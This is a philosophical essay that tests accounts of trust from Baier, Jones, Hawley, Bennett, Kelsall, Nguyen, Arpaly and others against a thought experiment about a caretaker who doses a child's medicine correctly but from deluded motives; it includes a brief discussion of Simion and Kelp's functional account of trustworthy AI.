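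Like the employer, the caretaker behaves well for the sake of a fantasy about the person she deals with. But the employer's fantasy demeans the women, and he presumably knows they would object, while the caretaker's fantasy exalts the girl. The father could still complain that he wants someone to care for his daughter as the child she is, and that the caretaker has been ignoring this. This complaint is weaker than the women's, particularly if the girl never finds out and nothing about her upbringing changes.

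Jones raises a more general objection in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, an undated draft that revises her earlier view. She takes up Hardin's example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer and the merchant Trifonov use army funds for their mutual profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they had an arrangement. Jones argues that Trifonov never treated the officer's dependence on him as a reason to do anything. He kept track of what the officer expected only because meeting those expectations was profitable. The caretaker in version A similarly keeps track of the girl's needs as a guide to what the prophet requires. For Jones, this would disqualify the caretaker, however long the girl's needs and the prophet's requirements coincide.

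Carolyn McLeod replaces goodwill with moral integrity, which she understands as doing what one thinks is morally right. According to *Demoralising Trust*, she worries that people will take goodwill to mean kind feelings. A doctor overly concerned with being kind might hold back a distressing diagnosis that his patient trusts him to give her. But people do not trust someone whose conscience would lead her to do terrible things, so McLeod adds that the trustee's moral outlook must be similar enough to the trustor's that the trustor can count on her to do what he trusts her to do.

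The caretaker in version A may have a great deal of integrity, since she thinks she has a sacred duty and has not neglected it once in two years. It is harder to say whether she shares the father's values, because they agree that the girl must have her medicine but disagree completely about why. McLeod judges similarity of values by whether the trustor can count on the trustee. The father can count on the caretaker, so she seems to meet McLeod's condition. But he might reasonably reply that a woman who values his daughter only as a prophet does not share his values in any sense he cares about.

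The table gives each account's verdict on the caretaker's motive, leaving her competence aside.

| Account | Motive that trust expects | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier | Goodwill | Probably fails | Passes |
| Jones (1996) | Goodwill, and being moved by the thought that others are counting on her | Fails | Passes |
| Hardin | An interest in keeping up the relationship | Passes | Passes |
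| McLeod | Moral integrity, with similar enough values | Unclear | Passes |
| Cogley | Goodwill that she owes the trustor | Fails | Passes |

The caretaker with the misread label would pass on every account too, since her motive is the same as in version B.

### Whom the goodwill is for

The explanation of version A depends on the claim that devotion to a prophet is not goodwill towards the girl. The relevant goodwill is towards her rather than her father, since few fathers would mind a caretaker who found them tiresome but adored their daughter.

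The claim that the caretaker's devotion is not directed at the girl at all is odd, however, because she is the only child in the house and the one who gets the medicine and the breakfast. A motives theorist has to explain how the girl can receive this care every day if it is meant for someone else.

One explanation is that the care would end if the caretaker learned the truth. But much ordinary love might also end if a false belief were corrected. Suppose a man brings up a boy he believes to be his son, learns from a test that the boy is not, and leaves. He treats the boy badly by leaving, but it would be strange to conclude that he had never cared about the boy. Or suppose a woman fell in love with her husband partly because she mistakenly believed he had done something brave that a stranger did. She loves her husband, not the stranger. If no affection that depends on a false belief could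 count as goodwill, people would have to doubt much of the goodwill they receive.

A better explanation draws on a distinction in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, where Jones separates the consideration someone acts on from the background that makes it matter to them. A man might help someone because she needs help, and her need might matter to him because he is her friend. The friendship is the background, but her need is still his reason for helping. Similarly, the man who falsely believes he is the boy's father may comfort him simply because the boy is crying. The false belief explains why the boy's tears matter so much to the man, but he is still acting for the boy's sake.

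In version A, by contrast, the caretaker's false belief supplies the reason itself, and she cares about the girl's health only because she believes the girl is the prophet. Jones also argues that someone is not trustworthy if she acts because she mistakenly thinks another person is counting on her. If the caretaker thinks that a prophet is counting on her, she is responding to a dependence that does not exist and overlooking the girl's real dependence on her.

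This explains version A well, but a small change to the story shows the explanation's limits. Suppose that the caretaker first took the girl for a prophet and then came to love her. She now wants the girl to be happy for her own sake, though she would lose interest if she stopped believing that the girl was a prophet. She has the same kind of goodwill towards the girl as the mistaken father has towards the boy. The widower would probably be less hurt to learn about this caretaker, but he might still be alarmed that her care depended on a delusion. If he would still hesitate to trust her, the lack of goodwill explains only part of his reaction to the original caretaker.

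Baier suggests another explanation, based on what the caretaker is trying to achieve. She describes an old-fashioned father who leaves his children in their mother's care and then suspects her of raising the girls to overthrow the patriarchy. He may still believe that she wants what is good for the children, but he stops trusting her because her idea of what that is conflicts with his. The widower has similarly discovered that his caretaker is raising the girl as a prophet. He and the caretaker agree about medicine and school, but they might disagree about what the girl should do with her life when she is fifteen.

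That is a reason not to trust the caretaker with the girl's upbringing. It is less clearly a reason not to trust her with the medicine, where she and the father want the same thing. If he fears that the disagreement will eventually affect the medicine too, his concern is again that her reliability is fragile.

### Whether competence explains version B

Baier, Jones and Cogley require competence as well as goodwill. Jones writes that "the incompetent deserve our trust almost as little as the malicious". A motives theorist can therefore say that the caretaker in version B has the right motive but is not competent to look after a child with epilepsy.

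This fits what the father is likely to feel. Cogley says in a note that if someone you properly trusted became incompetent, you would have no grounds to feel betrayed. That would explain why the discovery about the dead brother frightens the father more than it hurts him.

Baier also gives examples of people who mean well but aren't trustworthy. In one, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. However great his goodwill, he has gone beyond what the parents left to him. In another, a friend who promised to help Baier move house arrives on time and says that his mother has suddenly fallen ill, but that he left her to look after herself because he couldn't break his promise. Baier would not accept another promise from him.

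The friend is especially relevant because he kept his word and Baier still lost trust in him because of his judgement. But he did harm, or at least risked it, by leaving his mother, and anyone could see that he might misjudge something else. The caretaker has not neglected anyone, so if her competence is at fault, it must be for a reason that doesn't show in her conduct.

Competence may require dealing sensibly with the unexpected, as well as the ability to give the right care, which the caretaker has by stipulation. Even posting a letter can call for judgment. Baier points out that mailboxes in Washington were sealed on Inauguration Day, and that a parent who asks a child to post a letter trusts him to bring it home if that happens. Giving three millilitres of medicine also calls for judgment if the pharmacy supplies a bottle at double strength. The father may well doubt, reasonably, that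 a dead brother's instructions would allow for this. But that is a doubt about what the caretaker will do, and a risk theorist can give the same explanation. In the stricter version of the story, which removes such risks, the caretaker has this kind of competence too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that competence, as Jones understands it, can include moral skills, such as knowing what it means to be honest or caring. Perhaps caring for a sick child involves asking someone in a position to know what the child needs. If so, a woman who asks her dead brother lacks part of the skill of caring, even if she cares a great deal and the child does well.

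The caretaker with the misread label also got the dose from a faulty source, but the defender can reasonably reply that one mistake doesn't make a person incompetent, just as a good pianist who plays a wrong note is still a good pianist. That caretaker used a sensible method, reading what the pharmacist had printed, and made a mistake in applying it. The caretaker who listens to her brother relies every day on a method that has nothing to do with the girl's needs. Competence in this sense distinguishes version B from version C without predicting that anything will go wrong.

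But people do not usually judge competence this way. A woman might cook superbly by following recipes that she believes her late grandmother whispers to her. Her guests may find this strange, but they would hardly call her incompetent. If the caretaker's results are equally good, the defender has to explain why medicine is different without appealing to the danger of a wrong dose. He could say that a caretaker should act on real reasons, but that would add a new condition on trust beyond the ordinary requirement of skill.

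Even if the competence reply succeeds, it does not depend on the caretaker's motive. Suppose that the caretaker in version B does not love the girl, but is conscientious and wants to earn her wages. If she still takes the dose from her brother each morning, the father would probably be just as worried. Hawley, who requires competence but no particular motive, could accept the whole explanation. Version B would then not favor motives-based accounts over their rivals.

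A motives theorist might respond that love and competence are connected. Someone who really loves a child with epilepsy will want to be sure that the dose is right, and this caretaker has never looked at the doctor's sheet, so there is something wrong with her love. But she ignores the sheet because she thinks she has a better source, not because she is indifferent, and she may listen to that source more anxiously than most parents read a label. Baier's babysitter also counts against the proposal, since Baier grants him unlimited goodwill and still calls him untrustworthy. Defining love to include good judgement would produce the right verdict on version B, but only because the definition would then count competence as part of love.

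### Trust that survives disclosure

Another of Baier's ideas might explain version B without depending on whether the caretaker is competent. She proposes that a morally decent trust relationship should be able to survive each person learning what the other relies on to keep it going. A husband who relies on his wife's fear of him fails this test, because once she realizes this, she is likely to look for ways to become less vulnerable. Love and professional pride usually pass, since people who learn that others rely on these qualities in them tend, if anything, to live up to them. Ignorance and gullibility usually do not survive being discovered.

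If the father keeps the caretaker on in version B, he relies partly on her love, and he could happily tell her so. He also relies on her faith in her brother's dictation, because she gets the dose from it. He would find it much harder to tell her that he thinks the dictation is a delusion and is counting on it to continue. In version C, he can tell the caretaker about the smudged label, and she will be embarrassed and use the doctor's sheet from then on. Baier's test therefore seems to separate the two cases. It also suggests why the father might feel that something was wrong in version B even if the care were perfectly secure, since he and the caretaker could not be open with each other about how their arrangement worked.

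He would have even more to hide in version A, because the caretaker who serves the prophet has no motive for staying that he could honestly endorse. In version B he can at least tell the caretaker that he relies on her love.

Delusions are hard to correct, which is a difficulty for Baier's test. If the father told the caretaker what he thought of her brother's instructions, she might only feel sorry for him. The test is whether the quality he relies on would weaken once she knew, so an unshakable delusion would pass more easily than a mild one. Baier recognizes a problem of this kind. She assumes a normal psychology in which people resent having others exploit their weaknesses, and admits that without it "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" might pass.

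The test also concerns the relationship, for which the father is partly responsible. If he stays silent and takes advantage of the caretaker's delusion, he has reason to feel uncomfortable about his own conduct. This discomfort may be part of what troubles him, but it is not a reason to distrust her.

### Necessary and sufficient motives

Even if none of these explanations of version B works, motives-based accounts may still be true. If the father is right about the caretaker in version B, she has a good motive but is not trustworthy. This contradicts the claim that a good motive is sufficient for trustworthiness, which means that everyone who has one is trustworthy. It is compatible with the claim that a good motive is necessary, which means only that nobody is trustworthy without one.

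To refute the claim that the motive is necessary, a critic needs a case in which someone is trustworthy without it. Bennett looks for such cases in *Demoralising Trust*, where he argues against theories on which trusting someone involves expecting them to have a morally good motive. One of his examples, taken from Amy Mullin, is a regular chess partner. A player may trust her to be a good sport and to play with care, without thinking that she does so out of moral integrity or goodwill. Bennett thinks that a moral motive is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but he calls its insufficiency "less of a problem" for these theories, because they do not claim to be complete. He uses this insufficiency to introduce his own commitment-based theory.

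Version A bears on the claim that trust requires goodwill. The caretaker lacks goodwill, and the father stops trusting her, as Baier and Jones would expect. This supports their view, but not very strongly, because the father might also stop trusting her if she came to love the girl but her love still depended on the prophet.

Bennett's remark is fair to McLeod, whose idea of moral integrity does not cover whether a person is competent at what others trust her to do. It is less accurate about some of the other accounts in the table. According to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Hardin holds that being trustworthy in some matter is the same as having an interest in serving the trustor's interests in it, which makes the motive sufficient as well as necessary. The caretaker in version B has such an interest, because she loves the girl and wants to stay with her. If she is not trustworthy, Hardin's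 account, as Jones states it, is wrong.

Jones's 1996 definition and Cogley's are also meant to be complete, but neither makes a good motive sufficient on its own, because both include confidence in the other person's competence. Baier is more cautious and calls her account a beginning. Her final description of trust refers to competence and willingness to look after what one entrusts to others, without mentioning goodwill by name. So none of the three quite holds the third claim in the puzzle about version B, that reliability together with a good motive is enough for trust. They would accept something like it only if being reliable were the same as being competent.

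In her later draft, Jones argues against treating goodwill as a separate requirement. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the requirement is too narrow, since a person in a foul mood can still do what others are counting on her to do. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and the like, it just means having some positive motive. She now thinks that trustworthy people need only respond in the right way to the fact that someone is counting on them, and that this response is all the goodwill trust requires.

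In her new definition, Jones explicitly states that a person is trustworthy to someone in some area if and only if she is competent in it and would treat his counting on her there as a compelling reason to act. The caretaker who believes in the prophet does not meet this definition, because the father's dependence on her gives her no such reason. The caretaker who listens to her brother presumably treats it as a compelling reason, so by this definition she is trustworthy with the girl's medicine unless relying on a dead man for the dose makes her incompetent.

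## Accounts of trust that do without a special motive

The caretaker who takes dictation from her brother has every motive that motives-based accounts require, so the father's reaction to her may have little to do with motives. Several philosophers agree that trust is more than a judgement of risk but deny that trusting someone always involves expecting a special motive from them. They explain trust instead by the trustee's commitments, roles or obligations, or by the trustor's habit of not asking questions.

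### Hawley's definitions

Hawley set out her commitment account in a 2014 article and in a 2019 book, *How to Be Trustworthy*. Kelsall quotes Hawley's definitions in a later paper on whether trust requires reliance. On this account, a person trusts someone to do something if he believes she has a commitment to do it and relies on her to meet it. He distrusts her if he believes she has the commitment but does not rely on her to meet it. If he thinks she has no such commitment, he neither trusts nor distrusts her.

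The father believes that the caretaker is committed to giving the medicine. By these definitions, he trusts her if he keeps relying on her to give it, and distrusts her if he asks a neighbour to take over the doses. However uneasy he feels, he cannot distrust her while still relying on her to meet her commitment. Since Hawley disregards the caretaker's reasons for keeping the commitment, the account, taken at face value, explains away his distrust in both version A and version B.

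The definition of distrust oddly counts the father as distrusting the caretaker even in a case where he has no doubts about her. Suppose he changes his shifts and starts giving the medicine himself because he enjoys the time with his daughter, but never formally relieves the caretaker of the job. She still has the commitment and he no longer relies on her, which is enough for distrust on this definition. Kelsall objects on similar grounds to tying trust to reliance. Sarah needs a cat sitter and asks Tom, who lives on her street, rather than Anna, who lives in the next town. Sarah thinks Anna would do just as well, so it seems wrong to say that she doesn't trust Anna. Kelsall therefore defines trust as the belief that someone would keep a commitment if relied on to do so.

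This change makes the father's reaction even harder to explain. If he dismisses the caretaker but still believes she would have given every dose, he still trusts her with the medicine. Kelsall similarly accepts that Sarah can trust a cat-loving mortal enemy with the care of her cat, but with nothing else.

### What the caretaker committed herself to

Hawley's account can do better than this if the caretaker misunderstood what she was committing to. In version A, she may have thought she was vowing to protect a prophet, while the father thought she was agreeing to look after his daughter. But this is what *Demoralising Trust* calls a normative commitment, which does not depend on what a person privately has in mind. The paper points out that someone can take on such a commitment without knowing it, if she fails to realize that her words have led another person to expect something. The caretaker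 accepted the job and led the father to expect that she would care for this child. A delusion might prevent her from making a commitment if it kept her from understanding that she was agreeing to anything, but she plainly understood that she was.

In version B it is less clear what she agreed to do. Hawley thinks that many commitments are implicit. Someone who answers a question about whether there is beer in the fridge commits herself to answering honestly, without saying so. Similarly, a woman who takes on a sick child's medicine plausibly commits herself to giving it as the doctor prescribes, which means getting the dose from the doctor or from someone who passes on the doctor's instructions. If so, the caretaker who listens to her brother has given the right dose about 1,460 times in two years without ever doing what she committed to do. She also does not intend to do it, and Hawley holds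 that trustworthy people intend to keep their commitments.

The caretaker in version C does intend to follow the doctor's instructions. She looked for them on the label, where people normally find them, and misread it. A commitment theorist can therefore say that the caretaker in version B is untrustworthy and the one in version C merely made a slip, without mentioning love, duty or any other motive.

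One objection is that a theorist could explain any reaction by supposing that the trustee had broken some unspoken commitment. Hawley has a partial answer, which Simion and Kelp (2023) report in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* while criticizing her view. She thinks that people take on further commitments by entering into roles and relationships, so the job limits what a theorist can read into the agreement. Giving prescribed medicine, for example, plausibly includes consulting the prescription.

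This does not help with version A, in which the caretaker follows the doctor's sheet exactly. If the father is right to stop trusting her, it must be because of why she follows it, and Hawley has ruled that out as a reason.

### Bennett's requirement that the commitment motivate

Bennett thinks Hawley was wrong to rule out a motive requirement. In *Demoralising Trust*, he describes a forgetful friend who accepts a host's invitation to dinner on Thursday and then accepts David's invitation for the same evening. The host isn't worried, because he knows that David was inviting her to the same dinner. She will turn up as she said she would, but only by accident, and the host would not take this as evidence that she is trustworthy. Hawley could reply that the friend does not intend to keep her commitment to the host, which already counts against her. Bennett also concludes that when people trust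 someone, they expect her to be motivated by a commitment.

Bennett mainly has in mind what he calls psychological commitments, which are attachments to a person, project or value that someone knows give her a reason to act. They need not be moral. For example, a conference organizer may trust a colleague to do more than the job requires because the colleague cares about running a good conference. A broken attachment does not always involve wrongdoing either. Bennett describes two close friends, Andrea and Ben, who grow apart after Andrea spends a year abroad. Ben treats her kindly and honestly throughout, but he no longer wants to spend time with her, and this disappoints her trust without giving her grounds for moral complaint.

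This puts Bennett between Hawley and the motives theorists. Like Hawley, he bases trust on commitment and allows people to trust without thinking well of anyone's morals, but he agrees with Baier and Jones that someone who does the right thing from the wrong source has not lived up to trust. His account also describes the father's feelings in version A rather well. The father was mistaken in thinking the caretaker was attached to his daughter, and he can be badly hurt by this even though the caretaker has not deceived him or neglected any duty.

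Whether the father should stop trusting the caretaker depends on how one describes her commitment. Bennett adds that the trustor must share the commitment he ascribes to the trustee, in order to exclude confidence tricksters, who rely on their victims' commitments without trusting them. If the caretaker's commitment is to the prophet, the father does not share it. But Bennett also says two teachers can share a commitment to high standards when one holds it out of kindness to students and the other because she values an educated public. By the same reasoning, the father and the caretaker could share a commitment to the girl's health, he out of love and she out of reverence. Bennett's examples do not settle which description is right.

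In version B the caretaker has the right commitment, and her love for the girl moves her to give the medicine. But Bennett also requires that the trustor take her to be responsive to reasons. Kant's neighbours can trust him to keep to his schedule if they think he does so because he values routine, but if they think he has a pathological compulsion, they can only rely on the compulsion. Similarly, the father might say that he trusts the caretaker to do her best for his daughter but can only rely on her to get the dose right, because the dose comes from a delusion.

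However, a delusion differs somewhat from a compulsion, because the deluded caretaker in version B reasons sensibly from a false premise, as does the caretaker in version C, who misread the label. Bennett could reply that the two respond differently to reasons, since the caretaker in version C would give up her premise if someone showed her the doctor's sheet, and the one in version B might not. That difference is real, but Bennett requires only minimal confidence in the trustee's rationality, and a woman who runs a household and gets a child to school on time surely warrants that. His account justifies some loss of trust in version B if it requires more rationality than he says it does. He leaves an account of distrust to others.

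### Kelsall: trusting someone as a friend or as a nurse

Bennett and Hawley each look for a single account of what we expect of people we trust, but Kelsall thinks the answer depends on the relationship. His 2022 paper builds on the cases of the false friend Charlie, the reliable minion Renfield and the fallible friend Van Helsing.

Kelsall explains the judgements about these cases by distinguishing trusting someone to do something from trusting them as something. John trusts Charlie to keep a secret, and he trusts him as a friend. Keeping the secret requires discretion, while being a friend requires acting out of care. Charlie has the skill but not the motive, so he is not a trustworthy friend. Kelsall combines this distinction with Hawley's account. If John expected Charlie to keep his promise out of friendship, then Charlie arguably hasn't kept it.

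Other relationships call for other motives, and some perhaps for none. Kelsall imagines a devout Christian who vows to help a beggar. She has no particular goodwill towards him and helps because she thinks it is her Christian duty. The beggar knows this and trusts her as a Christian. Kelsall accepts that Renfield is more trustworthy as a minion than Van Helsing is as a friend, since nothing could make Renfield waver, but he thinks a trustworthy friend is better to have. A friend's trustworthiness also tends to last longer, because Van Helsing's friends do not have to keep him afraid or keep promising him immortality, as Dracula does with Renfield.

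Version A can be compared with the case of the Christian. An atheist beggar would think her reason for helping him was false, but he could still trust her. If so, acting on a false belief about the divine does not by itself make someone untrustworthy. On Kelsall's view, the relevant difference is that the beggar knew what he was trusting the Christian as, while the father did not know what he was trusting the caretaker as. The father could in principle start again and trust the caretaker as a believer in the prophet. That would be harder than trusting a Christian, because other people know a Christian's duties and can explain them to him. Nobody else belongs to the caretaker's religion, and the father would have to make sure that his daughter never did anything unworthy of a prophet.

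The same delusion should therefore matter more in some caretakers than in others. Suppose the caretaker is an old friend of the father's who moved in after his wife died. If she turns out to be serving a prophet, she fails him much as Charlie failed John, because he thought she was helping out of affection for him and his daughter. Now suppose she is a nurse from an agency. The father expected her to follow the doctor's instructions, which she does, but he never expected affection. He might find her beliefs alarming, but as a nurse she has let him down far less than the friend did, if at all.

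In version B the positions are reversed. A friend who believes her dead brother tells her the dose still gives the father everything he can ask of a friend. He might take over the measuring and be as fond of her as before. A nurse with the same belief is hardly acting as a nurse, even if she loves her patient and has never made a mistake. A live-in caretaker of two years is partly a friend and partly a professional, which may be why both delusions trouble the father.

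Kelsall considers the objection that he is reintroducing motives into a theory that was supposed to do without them. He replies that the motives come from the relationship and not from trust itself, so trust in general still requires no particular motive. He adds that bringing in motives is no more ad hoc than bringing in skills. We require discretion of someone we trust to keep a secret, for example, without making discretion part of the definition of trust.

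The comparison with skills is a good one, but it doesn't settle what each role requires. Most people have a fair idea of what friendship involves, and nurses have training and professional rules. It is much less clear what a live-in caretaker has to be like beyond doing the job well. If the only evidence that her role excludes instructions from the dead is that the father stops trusting her when he finds out about them, then the role cannot also explain why he stops. With that reservation, Kelsall's view explains the father's distrust in both versions, and it makes a prediction we could test by changing the caretaker's job.

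### Simion and Kelp: a disposition to meet obligations

Simion and Kelp object that on Hawley's account one can be trustworthy simply by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that refused every destination would never break a commitment, but nobody would call it trustworthy. They propose that being trustworthy means having a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Someone is maximally trustworthy at a task if her disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it is as strong as possible, and otherwise her degree of trustworthiness depends on how close she comes to this. To call her trustworthy without qualification is to say that she comes close enough, where the conversational context determines which tasks count and how strong the disposition has to be. If parents call George a trustworthy babysitter, for example, the relevant tasks include watching and feeding the children.

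The tasks that matter to the father include giving the medicine, and he would set a high standard for it. Both deluded caretakers meet that standard, since each is strongly disposed to give the right dose at the right time. The caretaker with the misread label does worse until someone corrects her, since her next label may not be smudged. The father ranks the caretakers in roughly the opposite order. If the obligation is only to give the right dose on time, Simion and Kelp have to say his distrust is a mistake.

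One might object that Charlie also has a strong disposition to meet his obligation to keep John's secret, yet John is surely right to think less of him. Simion and Kelp could answer by distinguishing between kinds of trustworthiness, as they do for babysitters and physicians. Charlie is trustworthy with secrets but is not a trustworthy friend, because he does not meet a friend's obligations of concern. This is close to Kelsall's view, and it would allow the father to say that the caretaker in version A is trustworthy with medicine but not as someone to raise a child.

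The account is designed to cover machines as well as people, which theories based on goodwill or character cannot easily do. Simion and Kelp derive the obligations of artefacts from their functions. A knife's design function is to cut, because its maker intended it to cut. Cutting is also its etiological function, the one that comes from its history, because knives have cut well, this has benefited people, and that is partly why knives still exist. If the two functions conflict, the etiological function prevails. Simion and Kelp imagine an AI system for diagnosing cancer whose design makes it crash whenever it meets a common kind of tumour. Such systems continue to exist partly because they recognize tumours, so this one isn't trustworthy, even though it works exactly as its designers planned. On this view, an AI system is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet the norms that come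 from its functions, whether or not it has anything like a will.

These norms concern how a thing works as well as what it produces. Simion and Kelp say that a heart functions properly when it works in a way that reliably enough pumps blood in normal conditions. A heart that beats at an abnormal rate is malfunctioning, and presumably still would be if some other abnormality happened to keep the blood flowing normally.

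Simion and Kelp do not apply this standard to a person's methods, but it would support the earlier contrast between a slip in a sound method and reliance on an unsound one, since reading a label gives the right dose in normal conditions and listening to a dead brother does not. By this standard, something would be wrong with the caretaker in version B even if her brother's instructions were certain to stay accurate. But the standard applies to her only if she is obliged to find the dose in a normal way as well as to get it right, and Simion and Kelp do not specify in their definition whether she is.

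### Nguyen: trust as not asking

Hawley, Bennett, Kelsall, and Simion and Kelp all look for something that the trustee has or lacks. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that consists entirely in the trustor's attitude. To trust something to do a job, in this sense, is to be disposed both to take for granted that it will and to brush aside questions about whether it will. People can have this attitude towards ropes and the ground as well as towards each other. An experienced climber gives her rope no thought. A novice may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use and still worry about hers halfway up a wall. She then relies on the rope without yet trusting it. Distrust, for Nguyen, is an actively questioning attitude, like that of someone who tests every step across a muddy field. There is also a neutral state, in which people neither look for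 questions nor resist them.

Before his discovery, the father could go to work without thinking about the eight o'clock dose, but now he wonders about it every morning. Nguyen describes a similar change in himself after another driver lost control of a car and hit him head-on. He still thought as well of other drivers and relied on them just as much, but he could no longer take them for granted. Likewise, the father can believe everything the psychiatrist tells him and keep the caretaker on, yet still distrust her. Hawley's definitions do not allow this. Nguyen's account also fits version C, in which the father has nothing more to ask once he has shown the caretaker the doctor's sheet.

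Many philosophers would object that this is not really trust, since a rope can't betray anyone. Nguyen replies that people who have lived through earthquakes do say the ground betrayed them. He thinks that even if this is a metaphor, there must be some reason people use it. On his account, people who trust something make it part of how they think and act, so its failure feels like the failure of their own memory or hands.

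A more pressing objection in the caretaker case is that Nguyen explains why the father asks questions but not whether he should. According to Nguyen, an ordinary reason to doubt that something will perform is not enough to defeat this kind of trust. If the caretaker is no more likely to fail than anyone else, the father does not have even an ordinary reason, and his worry looks like the novice climber's nerves. Nervous climbers can train by falling onto the rope over and over until they are bored. The father could likewise measure what is left in the bottle every night until he got bored and stopped. He would then trust the caretaker again in Nguyen's sense, while still believing that she takes her orders from a dead man. Nguyen can fairly reply that he is describing only one form of trust, and that the father may not have recovered the others, but then version B has to be explained by the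 other theories.

Nguyen's remarks on testimony suggest a better answer. He says that people who accept what someone tells them without question are deferring to deliberation that took place elsewhere. This reliance extends further than they realize. A patient who relies on her doctor is relying on the researchers the doctor relies on, and on the statisticians whose methods those researchers used. The father left the dose to the caretaker, so he was relying on whoever she got it from. In version C that was a pharmacist, who made a mistake, and in version B she got it from nobody. The father had stopped asking about the dose because he wrongly assumed that someone who knew had already worked it out.

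This gives him a good reason to start asking again, but less clearly a reason to keep asking. He can check the caretaker's doses against the doctor's sheet and see that they match. In the version of the case that removes all extra risk, he already knows that they always will. If he is still right to distrust her then, it must be because he objects to how she arrives at the dose, even though the dose is correct.

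### Whether a condition on reasons returns

In all the explanations of version B that come closest to working, the problem is where the caretaker gets the dose. A commitment theorist can say that she undertook to get it from the doctor, and Kelsall can say that a nurse has to get it from the doctor. Bennett explicitly requires some responsiveness to reasons. These accounts seem to reintroduce a requirement of good reasons without calling it that.

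Hawley and Kelsall can reply that the requirement comes from a particular agreement or role, not from trust itself. This reply has some merit. The woman who cooks from recipes she thinks her late grandmother whispers to her can be trusted with dinner, presumably because nobody expects a cook to have good grounds for her recipes. If trust always required good reasons, her guests would have to hesitate.

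We can test the reply by changing the agreement. Suppose that when the father hired the caretaker, he told her that he didn't mind how she kept track of the dose as long as she got it right. She then never committed to consulting the doctor's sheet, so she breaks no commitment by listening to her brother. The father would probably be just as shaken to learn that she had, and would say that this was not what he had meant, which suggests that his reaction doesn't depend on the commitment. Hawley could answer that he had released her from only one method, and that she was still committed to using some sensible one. But if nobody mentions a commitment, and it remains in force even when the trustor seems to waive it, it begins to look like a condition on trusting anyone with a child's medicine.

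Kelsall could accept that and say that it belongs to the role of looking after a sick child but not to the role of cook. He would then have to explain why the first role includes it. The natural explanation is that carers who ignore the doctor's instructions tend to harm the children in their care, but this caretaker is, by stipulation, no more likely to harm the child than any other.

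## The view that the trustee must act for good reasons

Since the explanations of version B repeatedly rely on good reasons, a theorist could make good reasons part of trust. On this view, to trust someone to do something is to expect her to do it because of the facts that count in favour of doing it, and she is trustworthy in that matter only if she acts because of those facts. The father assumed that the caretaker gave three millilitres because that dose prevents seizures, and in version B he was wrong.

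In version B, the caretaker's motivating reason for the dose is her brother's supposed instruction, and no normative reason matches it. Nothing in her reasoning makes three millilitres a more likely answer than five. In that sense she is right by luck, even though she has never been wrong. This is a criticism of her reasoning, not a prediction that she will fail, so it would still apply if the care were perfectly secure.

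### Reasons for trusting someone

The condition concerns the caretaker's reasons for what she does, whereas Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, asks what can count as a reason for trusting someone. A new caretaker might unsettle the father's daughter, or the present one might be heartbroken to leave. These are reasons to keep the present caretaker, but on Hieronymi's view they can't be the father's reasons for trusting her, because they don't bear on whether she will give the medicine. Someone who hands over something valuable for such reasons, despite having doubts, is only entrusting it. Full trust includes the belief that the other person will do what they are trusted to do.

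Even a well-supported belief may not amount to trust. Hieronymi imagines a friend who is accused of a serious mistake and asks to be believed when she says she is innocent. One could believe her after concluding that she usually tells the truth, but that would be treating her "like a good thermometer". Hieronymi tentatively offers an alternative based on how people think about their own futures. A woman who intends to go to a lecture at noon usually expects to be there because the topic looks interesting and the speaker is a friend, not because she has studied her own habits. Hieronymi suggests that trusting another person means relying on that person's reasons in much the same way, while assuming that she is competent and means well. The most important of these reasons is that one is counting on her.

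Hieronymi's suggestion helps describe what the father has lost, although she does not say that the other person's reasons must be good. He used to reason directly from his daughter's needs to what the caretaker would do. The girl needed three millilitres, so the caretaker would give her three. Now he has to add a fact about the caretaker's psychology. She hears a voice that has always named the right number. He still expects the same dose tomorrow, but in the way he would expect a thermometer to be right. In version A he has to add that the caretaker takes the girl for a prophet. In version C he has to allow for the misreading only until he has shown her the doctor's sheet.

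This fits the father's reactions to all three versions, although Hieronymi calls the suggestion "very sketchy". But it does not show that the trustee's reasons have to be good. If the father also believed in the dead brother, he could reason directly from the brother's instructions to the dose, and he would trust the caretaker completely. To explain why his trust would be misplaced, a theorist needs a standard for the reasons themselves.

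### Moral worth

Philosophers who write about moral worth have such a standard, but they apply it to praise. The moral worth of an act is the extent to which it reflects well on the person who does it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly discusses Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing but deserves little credit, because it seems to be an accident that the profitable choice is also the fair one.

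Arpaly thinks the grocer's good conduct would be accidental even if the desire for profit did not so often lead people astray. She imagines a world in which some invisible hand ensures that the profit motive reliably produces right acts. In her view, the grocer would still do the right thing by accident, just as someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal is reading a superior novel by accident. She concludes that people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right.

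Markovits (2010) defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. She holds that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's "motivating reasons for acting coincide with the reasons morally justifying the action" (quoted in Fearnley (2022), *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*). Neither Arpaly nor Markovits is writing about trust, and people can trust a bus driver without thinking that he deserves moral praise for stopping at red lights. But the caretaker case requires Arpaly's method of holding good conduct fixed and varying only its source.

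Another of her examples is close to version A. Ron badly wants to kill Tamara, but he leaves her alone because she is Jewish. He believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He wants to do the right thing and does it, but Tamara's being Jewish has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her. The caretaker who believes in the prophet also does what she sees as her duty, for a reason that has nothing to do with why the girl should have her medicine. Tamara may be safe with Ron, but if she found out why, she would hardly say she trusted him with her life.

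Arpaly also explains how a discovery can change the significance of a long record. Steve is a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. His attendance speaks well of him if it shows devotion to his students, but not if he turns out to have a blind work ethic that he would have followed just as faithfully while managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. For Arpaly, a record is only evidence of what someone cares about, and other evidence can override it. In version A, the father had two years of evidence that the caretaker cared about his daughter, and one discovery outweighed it.

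By Arpaly's standard, however, the caretaker's action in version B has great moral worth. The girl's need for her medicine makes it right to give it, and the caretaker gives it for that reason. She is wrong about where the number comes from, but Arpaly asks only that people respond to what matters morally. A woman who gets up every morning for two years to protect a child from seizures deserves admiration, even if she is deluded about who is talking to her. Moral worth is therefore of little use for version B, though it is a good model for version A, which the goodwill theorists could already explain.

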